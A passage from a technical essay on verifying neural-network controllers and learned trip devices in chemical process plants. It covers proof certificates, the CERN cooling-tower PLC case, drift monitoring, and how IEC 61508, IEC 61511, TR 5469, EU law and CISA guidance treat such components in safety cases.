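| Marabou in 2023 (Zhou and colleagues) | False 100% result on one set of questions | Naturally, during a competition |
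| Zhou and colleagues | Bugs in three verifiers | Real bugs, constructed tests |
| Troxell and colleagues | Several tolerance problems and one bug | Real faults, constructed tests |

A stronger remedy is a verifier that writes out a proof for a separate program to check. Suppose the claim is that the original reactor controller cools at every reading from 1 to 5 °C, where its command is −0.6y. If some reading broke the claim, both of these would hold:

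−0.6y ≥ 0 and y − 1 ≥ 0

Multiplying the second inequality by 0.6 and adding the first gives −0.6 ≥ 0, which is false. The verifier only has to record the multipliers, 1 and 0.6, and the checker repeats the calculation with exact fractions. If the verifier split the problem into cases, the checker needs a contradiction for each case and confirmation that the cases cover every possibility.

Finding the multipliers can take hours, but checking them is quick and needs only a short program that people can inspect. A bug in the search may waste time, but it can't produce a false proof that passes the check. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing methods work only with a specific verifier. A checked proof also applies only to exact arithmetic, so the rounding analysis is still needed.

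### From the network file to the plant's program

The closest example to a real installation is a neural controller for a cooling tower at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023) checked a preliminary version written for a programmable logic controller (PLC), the standard industrial control computer. The neural controller uses three temperatures to choose an operating mode and a fan speed. The researchers worked only on the code and in a simulator, and did not model a trip. Later CERN slides, *BE ICS activities*, confirm that the network was not yet deployed. They also distinguish the network's design, the PLC source code and the executable program, and an error can enter at each step from one to the next.

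Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had to translate the weights by hand, drop the network's final function and split the network in two before they could use the fast verifier nnenum. It returned a result in under a second, but it could not check the rule that the fan must run at 60% to 100% in ventilation mode, because that rule involves both halves of the network. PLCverif, which analyses the PLC code directly, took 41 minutes and found a violation. The researchers then replayed PLCverif's counterexamples in the manufacturer's PLC simulator to check that they were real.

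They also tested every input within the expected ranges. The program received temperatures in steps of 0.1 °C, so there were only 273,921 combinations, and the test took less than five minutes. Running such a test on the PLC itself would give a proof about single commands that covers the compiler and the rounding. The proof would not cover a forged reading outside the ranges unless the program clipped its inputs first. Like a uniform grid, such a test is practical only when the controller takes few readings.

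### Filters, delays, valves and operators

An exact copy of the network can still misbehave if the equipment around it differs from the model. On the reactor, small omissions have large effects:

| Difference from the proof | Largest deviation with 2 °C errors |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 °C |
| A filter averages each reading equally with the previous filtered value | 3.3 °C |
| Each reading arrives one minute late | 5.1 °C |
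| Wrong scaling halves each reading before the attacker adds the error | 6 °C |
| Each reading arrives two minutes late | Swings grow even with correct readings |

A single test can check the filter, scaling and delay together. During commissioning, the engineer feeds a known, changing signal into the transmitter's terminals and records what reaches the network and when.

A weaker actuator may invalidate one claim but not another. With the fouled cooling of the earlier example, a reactor that starts within 2.4 °C of its set-point still stays within that range, because keeping it there takes only 0.24 of the remaining 1.5 units. But the certificate's guarantee of recovery from any temperature below 50 °C no longer holds. Comparing commands with the measured valve position or coolant flow would reveal the weakened actuator.

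Operators may also take over, as they could at the ENEOS plant. If someone switches the reactor to manual at 2.4 °C and leaves the heating and cooling at zero, the reactor trips after 23 minutes. The proof does not cover the time in manual. It applies again after the switch back to automatic if the temperature is then inside a set the proof covers. The program can check this before it accepts the switch.

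### Noticing that the plant has changed

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives three causes of mismatch between training and operation: training data with gaps, simulators that differ from reality, and rare situations that become common. Such a mismatch invalidates a statistical guarantee based on the old conditions. A proof that covers every reading in a range does not depend on how often each reading occurs, so it still holds, but only while the process fits the model.

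Fouled equipment and new feedstock can break that fit. A simple monitor can forecast each reading from the last one:

forecast = 1.1 × (last reading) + (command)

If the model is right and every reading is within 2 °C of the truth, the forecast can miss by at most 2 + 1.1 × 2 = 4.2 °C. A larger miss proves that at least one of these assumptions has failed. In the earlier case, where a more concentrated feed raised the growth factor to 1.7 and readings were always 2 °C too low, an alarm set at this limit would sound at minute 6, four minutes before the trip.

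Smaller changes stay hidden below the 4.2 °C threshold, so the monitor should also estimate the growth factor from many readings. If ordinary disturbances move the temperature much more than sensor noise does, about 20 hours of data gives the factor to within 0.05. That is fast enough for fouling but too slow for a sudden change of feed. (An attacker who controls the readings can deceive both checks, as the previous section explained.)

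A learned novelty detector could monitor for changes that no equation describes, but the National Academies conclude that engineers cannot check its assumptions before deployment. The detector can add warnings but should not replace the physical checks.

Recalibrating a transmitter can void an exhaustive test of the controller. Suppose the spiked controller receives readings only in steps of 0.1 °C, such as 2.95 and 3.05 °C. A test of all 1,000 possible readings between −50 and 50 °C correctly finds no fault. If a technician then corrects the transmitter by 0.05 °C, a reading of exactly 3 °C becomes possible, and the controller responds to it with full heating.

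### Retraining and plant change management

Retraining the network invalidates every proof that depends on its weights, but not the earlier proof for the limiting logic. The engineer can plan for updates by proving the loop's bound for any command within r of the original network's, then using a verifier to check that the new network's command stays within r throughout the operating range. With r = 0.5, the reactor's bound is 3.4 °C. Each update must be compared with the original network because many small changes can add up.

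In a proposal from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), Myklebust and colleagues separate these tasks. A monitoring component checks the network's inputs and outputs for drift and maintains an index of how far the network has degraded. An updating component retrains the network offline, re-verifies it and supplies a replacement. A supervisor, preferably a person, controls the updates and decides how to respond to the monitor's findings. This separation prevents a network from adapting to a faulty sensor without anyone noticing. The proposal also adds monitoring and retraining decisions to the IEC 61511 lifecycle, because existing functional-safety standards do not cover them.

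IEC 61511 already includes a phase for modifications, so re-verification can start there. The engineer attaches the proof's assumptions to the form that staff complete before changing the plant. New weights, a new compiler or a new processor require fresh checks of the program. A new filter, sampling rate or valve requires a new loop proof, unless the old proof allowed for the difference. New feedstock or a recalibrated sensor requires evidence that the process and reading errors remain within the ranges the proof covers. Fouling occurs without a change form, so the monitor's alarm must trigger the same review. Until the review is complete, a conventional controller that has its own current proof can run the loop.

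| Proof assumption | Observable sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| The plant runs the verified weights | The file's checksum differs from the one stored with the proof |
| The program's commands are within r of the proven ones | A replayed reading gives a larger difference |
| The verifier is correct | A checker rejects its proof, or it "proves" a planted failure safe |
| Readings arrive with the right value and on time | A known test signal arrives altered or late |
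| Reading errors are at most 2 °C | Two transmitters on the same temperature differ by more than 4 °C |
| The actuator delivers what the controller commands | Valve position or coolant flow does not match the command |
| The growth factor is 1.1 | The forecast misses by more than 4.2 °C, or the long-term estimate moves away from 1.1 |
| The proven controller is in charge | The loop is in manual, or another component is overriding commands |
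| The process started inside the proven set | The temperature is outside that set when automatic control begins |

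## Deciding what the evidence is worth in a safety case

An engineer with a proof, a monitor that checks its assumptions and a record of failed attacks must still convince an independent assessor, who judges whether the plant may rely on the safety function. The engineer presents the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case divides a main claim, such as "the reactor vessel does not burst", into smaller claims until a test, a proof or a record supports each one.

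### What a SIL claim contains

Part of a SIL claim is the PFD, which the engineer calculates from hardware failure rates. The other main part concerns systematic faults, which are mistakes in the design or the program. Every copy of a device has the same faults, and they cause a failure whenever the conditions that trigger them occur. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the software part of IEC 61508, nobody can in general quantify the probability of such failures. The standard therefore grades the methods that developers use to avoid and find mistakes. This grade, called systematic capability, runs from 1 to 4, as SIL does. If a function's hardware reaches SIL 3 but its software reaches only capability 1, the function is SIL 1.

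A trained network's wrong answer is a systematic fault in this sense, because the same readings produce it every time. But many of the methods for avoiding such faults suit written code better than trained weights. TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, goes through the standard's software tables row by row. Coding standards work for the library that runs a network but are very difficult to apply to the trained model. Tracing each line of software back to a written requirement is also hard when the requirement is one such as "detect every pedestrian", because nobody can list all the cases. An assessor therefore has less to grade than for ordinary software.

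### Why a SIL and a certificate do not convert into each other

Suppose two suppliers offer learned trip devices for the small reactor. A verifier has proved that device A orders a trip whenever the true temperature is above 20 °C, for every reading error up to 2 °C. However, the device's output relay sticks on 1 demand in 20, so its PFD is at least 0.05, which is SIL 1 at best. The proof is still correct because it covers only the calculation.

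Device B has excellent hardware that fails on 1 demand in 10,000. Its network misses one narrow pattern of readings, which occurs in 1 of every 5,000 ordinary demands. The combined PFD is about

0.0001 + 0.0002 = 0.0003

which is in the SIL 3 range. No certificate can cover that pattern, and an attacker who can reproduce it blocks the trip every time.

A certificate does help with a probability calculation by removing one unknown. If the network is correct whenever the certificate's assumptions hold, then

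chance of failure ≤ chance of a hardware failure + chance that an assumption fails

The engineer must get the last number from a source other than the proof. With the same proof, this term is at least 0.01 if 1 demand in 100 comes with a reading error above 2 °C, but could be a hundred times smaller if only 1 in 10,000 does. There is no trustworthy number for a deliberate attack.

### What a certificate can support

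A robustness proof is most directly useful as evidence for a requirement with a bounded error, such as "with reading errors of up to 2 °C, the reactor stays within 2.4 °C of its set-point". This requirement is exact, unlike "detect every pedestrian", and an assessor can trace it to a proof. TR 5469 calls formal proof "hardly possible" for a whole AI application because of the amount of code. Current verifiers can often give exact answers about the decisions of a small neural controller, so this is too pessimistic for the controller, but it is fair for the rest of the application.

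A certificate can also support a limit on how often the controller places demands on the SIS. The original reactor controller cannot cause a trip with errors of up to 16 °C, so a demand from this loop requires something outside the proof. Suppose plant records give these frequencies:

| Event outside the proof | Frequency | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| A reading is wrong by more than 16 °C | Once in 20 years | 0.05 |
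| The heating or cooling does not follow the command | Once in 25 years | 0.04 |
| The controller's hardware fails | Once in 25 years | 0.04 |
| The process behaves outside the modelled range | Once in 50 years | 0.02 |

The total is 0.15 a year, or at most one demand in about seven years. With a PFD of 0.005, the SIS fails to stop the temperature rise about once in 1,300 years. Without the certificate, the table would need another line, for wrong commands in response to good readings, that nobody could fill in with confidence. The table has no line for an attack, so the safety case has to treat attacks separately.

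If a control system does not itself meet IEC 61511, the engineer may not assume under that standard that it fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years. A stronger proof therefore cannot lower the claimed demand rate below that.

The third use is to verify a fallback. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025), a conceptual paper with no experiment, considers a plant in which one control system handles both control and safety. A monitor and the old control logic must together keep the plant safe if engineers add a learned controller. As in the Simplex scheme, proofs about the trigger and recoverable sets can show that the monitor hands over control in time and that the old logic can recover. The safety case must also show that neither the learned controller nor the monitor can make the old logic fail, which requires evidence about processors,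 power supplies and networks. Under attack, the monitor also needs enough readings that the attacker has not corrupted.

### The row that people quote against AI

Engineers often cite IEC 61508 as advising against AI above SIL 1. The advice comes from one row in a table of software architecture techniques in part 3. Braband and Schäbe quote the row as "Artificial intelligence / fault correction", graded NR (not recommended) for SIL 2 to SIL 4. Neighbouring rows include other ways to cope with faults, such as retrying a failed operation and falling back to reduced service.

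Part 7 of the standard explains that the row covers AI that supports fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervisory actions, using rules that developers might derive directly from the specification. This sounds like older rule-based expert systems rather than a network trained on data. Braband and Schäbe point out that AI that performs a control system's normal function is a feature, not a reaction to a fault.

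The popular interpretation is therefore too broad. The row would apply to a network inside an SIS that reconstructs the reading of a failed transmitter. It does not directly cover a neural flame detector or a learned trip, although both must still meet the rest of the standard. The FL4000H's SIL 3 certificate doesn't show how certifiers interpret the row, because it doesn't mention the detector's network.

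The next row, on dynamic reconfiguration, has the same grade. TR 5469's example of this technique is a robot whose weights change as it learns, so the row would apply to a safety function that kept learning in service. TR 5469's own classification allows learning during operation only at usage level D, where the AI has no effect on the safety function.

### A new edition that depends on an unfinished specification

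The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 remains in force. The final vote on part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) still lists the document as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The new edition adds very little of its own on AI. IEC's draft of part 3 confines the subject to references in its scope, and TR 5469 lists the fault-correction row as under review, so the row may change or disappear. The main addition is a set of definitions for three classes of software technology, a scheme that TR 5469 also uses:

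- Class I: developers can build and review the technology under existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can close the gap.
- Class III: no known methods can close the gap.

BSI, the British standards body, published a draft scope under which part 1 applies on its own to class I, but to class II only in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to a note, the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A buyer could easily mistake such a SIL for one that covers the network's decisions. BSI's draft scope for part 3 names all three classes without this distinction, and the final text will have to resolve the difference.

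TS 22440 is still in preparation. DIN's project entry for part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, describes requirements for use alongside the existing functional safety standards. Part 3 will contain examples of application and, according to BSI, general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. Comments on the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute. If the new IEC 61508 is published before TS 22440, the route for class II software will depend on an unpublished document.

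Until then, TR 5469 is the most detailed guidance available. It is informative, so it contains no requirements for a supplier to meet. It places deep learning models in class II or III, and for class III it identifies no adequate method at any usage level from A1 to C. This affects even a controller protected by a conventional SIS, because such a controller belongs to level C. A certificate can help move a small network into class II because it supplies a precise property and a way to verify it.

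TR 5469 also warns that existing standards for ordinary software do not sufficiently address inputs that make a model give wrong answers without any software fault. It recommends assessing the effect of such inputs on the whole safety function, including the sensors and any processing before the network. The third edition of IEC 61508 will require engineers to consider malevolent actions in the hazard and risk analysis, but leave the protective measures to security standards such as IEC 62443. That analysis is the natural place to choose the perturbation set, and an assessor who finds a bound of 2 °C in a certificate should be able to find the reason for it there.

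### IEC 61511 and European law

Process plants mainly follow IEC 61511, which has not changed recently. The set of documents sold as IEC's *Functional safety* (2026) still contains part 1 from 2016 with its 2017 amendment. The standard has no special rules for learned components, but several of its general rules apply to them.

The basic process control system must be separate from and independent of the SIS to the extent needed to protect the SIS's integrity. The owner must also carry out a security risk assessment that identifies threats to the SIS, the weaknesses they could exploit and the consequences. A transmitter that serves both a neural controller and the trip logic is a problem under both rules. The owner can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for a protective layer inside the control system. This limit applies to a safety filter or fallback in that system whether its proof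 covers one minute or unlimited time.

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set its high-risk rules to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses, which include safety components in the supply of gas, water, heating and electricity. For safety components of regulated products such as machinery, the rules were to start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so an owner should check the amended law before planning around either set. Running an ordinary chemical plant is not a listed use, but the plant may buy components that the product rules cover.

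### What the security agencies advise

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK issued voluntary guidance for owners of critical infrastructure. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, advises that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

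The guidance's reason is that AI is unreliable, and in particular that it can produce plausible but false information. That argument applies strongly to a language model but less clearly to a small network with fixed weights, because a verifier can bound all of its outputs. The guidance also lists small pre-trained models in local controllers among its examples of established and potential uses, for tasks such as detecting anomalies and "maintaining a known safe state". It advises against giving a supervisor like Alhazmi's the final decision on a trip, but this does not amount to a ban on every neural network near a safety function.

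CISA and its partner agencies recommend that any process using AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and that owners set thresholds for doing so. They also recommend that owners add the AI system's failure states, and ways of bypassing it, to their safety procedures. They advise limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice.

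An operator is a weak defence when the process is fast. On the small reactor, a forged reading leads to a trip at step 4, and the operator sees the same false reading as the controller. The guidance partly addresses this by suggesting that staff learn to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses. It also warns that relying heavily on AI erodes the skills needed for manual control. This advice suits a column that needs adjustment every 15 minutes much better than a reactor that can run away in seven minutes.

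### Keeping learning outside the SIS

Winther and Fredriksen argue that an AI system can be used safely even if nobody can show that the AI itself is safe, which is what engineers often mistakenly try to prove. With an independent conventional safety function, unexpected behaviour by the network causes a trip, so it becomes a reliability problem instead of a safety problem. The assessor then needs no evidence about the network's internal workings, and the owner can use the most capable network available and retrain it freely.

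To limit needless trips, Winther and Fredriksen add a monitor that can return control to the old controller. They conclude that safety will be unchanged, provided that the new equipment cannot affect the safety function. Their conclusion leaves out the demand rate, which can rise even with perfect separation. The safety case therefore needs a limit on the demand rate as well as proof of independence, which must extend to the sensors.

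With those additions, this is the best-supported position for a controller. It doesn't depend on unfinished standards, and it matches how ENEOS runs its column.

### Admitting it behind a conventional limiter

A limiter lets a learned component do more while keeping the proof simple, because the assessor examines only a few lines of conventional logic. But TR 5469 cautions that simple limits can inhibit a network so much that it merely imitates the limiter. The reactor's limiting logic has this weakness.

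A learned trip can have a limiter too. If a conventional threshold and a network can each shut the plant down, the network can add trips but cannot prevent the threshold from causing one. This arrangement leads to more needless trips, which an attacker may be able to trigger deliberately.

The limiter works when the network adds caution, but not when the network's job is to dismiss false alarms, as in a flame detector. A simple conventional detector running in parallel would raise those alarms again, and letting the network overrule it would bring back the danger of a missed fire.

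### Admitting it on the strength of an argument

For tasks like flame detection, refusing learned components could mean accepting a worse detector. Braband and Schäbe would admit these components as statistical models whose errors count against the random-failure budget. The developer would have to disclose the model to the assessor, who would check whether it suits the problem and whether the training data represent the operating conditions. They also want either no errors on the training data or a well-founded error probability, because one misclassified example may mean that the model misclassifies a whole region around it.

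TR 5469 describes almost the same procedure, but without the step that assigns part of the failure budget. Without that step, a network could use up a SIL's whole allowance in addition to what the hardware uses. In either version, the mismatches between training and operation that the National Academies list would make the number in the budget unreliable.

At SIL 2, a few hundred independent demands without a failure can support the statistical part of a claim. Winther and Fredriksen doubt that testing can ever provide enough assurance, but the 1993 results they cite concern very high reliability, so their objection is too broad for low-demand functions. Their objection is much stronger when an attacker chooses the demand.

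A credible argument for a learned detector or trip therefore has to combine sampling for ordinary demands, a certificate for bounded tampering, and security measures for tampering beyond that bound. Winther and Fredriksen mention AMLAS, a six-stage method for assembling such an argument while developers build the component. It can organize the evidence but can't supply what is missing. In 2020, Braband and Schäbe knew of no complete published safety argument for any AI application. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) still called the verification of learned subsystems in safety-critical applications an open question.

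### Claims, evidence and gaps

| Position | Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected controller | Bounded reading errors cannot cause a trip | Closed-loop certificate, checks on the installed program, plant data for the error bound and process model | Behaviour under larger errors or a forged reading |
| Protected controller | It causes no more than a stated number of demands a year | The certificate, a frequency for each event that breaks its assumptions, and the plant's trip records | How often someone will attack |
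| Protected controller | A fallback takes over in time | Proofs of the trigger and recoverable sets, a timed handover test, enough honest readings | Safety when more channels are false than the monitor tolerates |
| Learned detector | It meets the PFD for ordinary demands | Hardware failure rates, development evidence, independent test demands | Performance on demands unlike those in the test |
| Learned detector | Bounded tampering cannot hide a tested fire | A certificate that the score stays above the alarm threshold for that fire | Untested fires and larger changes to the signal |
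| Learned trip decision | It can add trips but cannot block one | An independent conventional trip that can act alone | The rate of needless trips under attack, and hazards the conventional trip does not cover |
| Learned trip decision | It can replace a conventional trip at a stated SIL | All the evidence for a detector, plus proof that it orders a trip throughout the dangerous region | Resistance to forged readings, and whether assessors will accept the argument before TS 22440 is complete |
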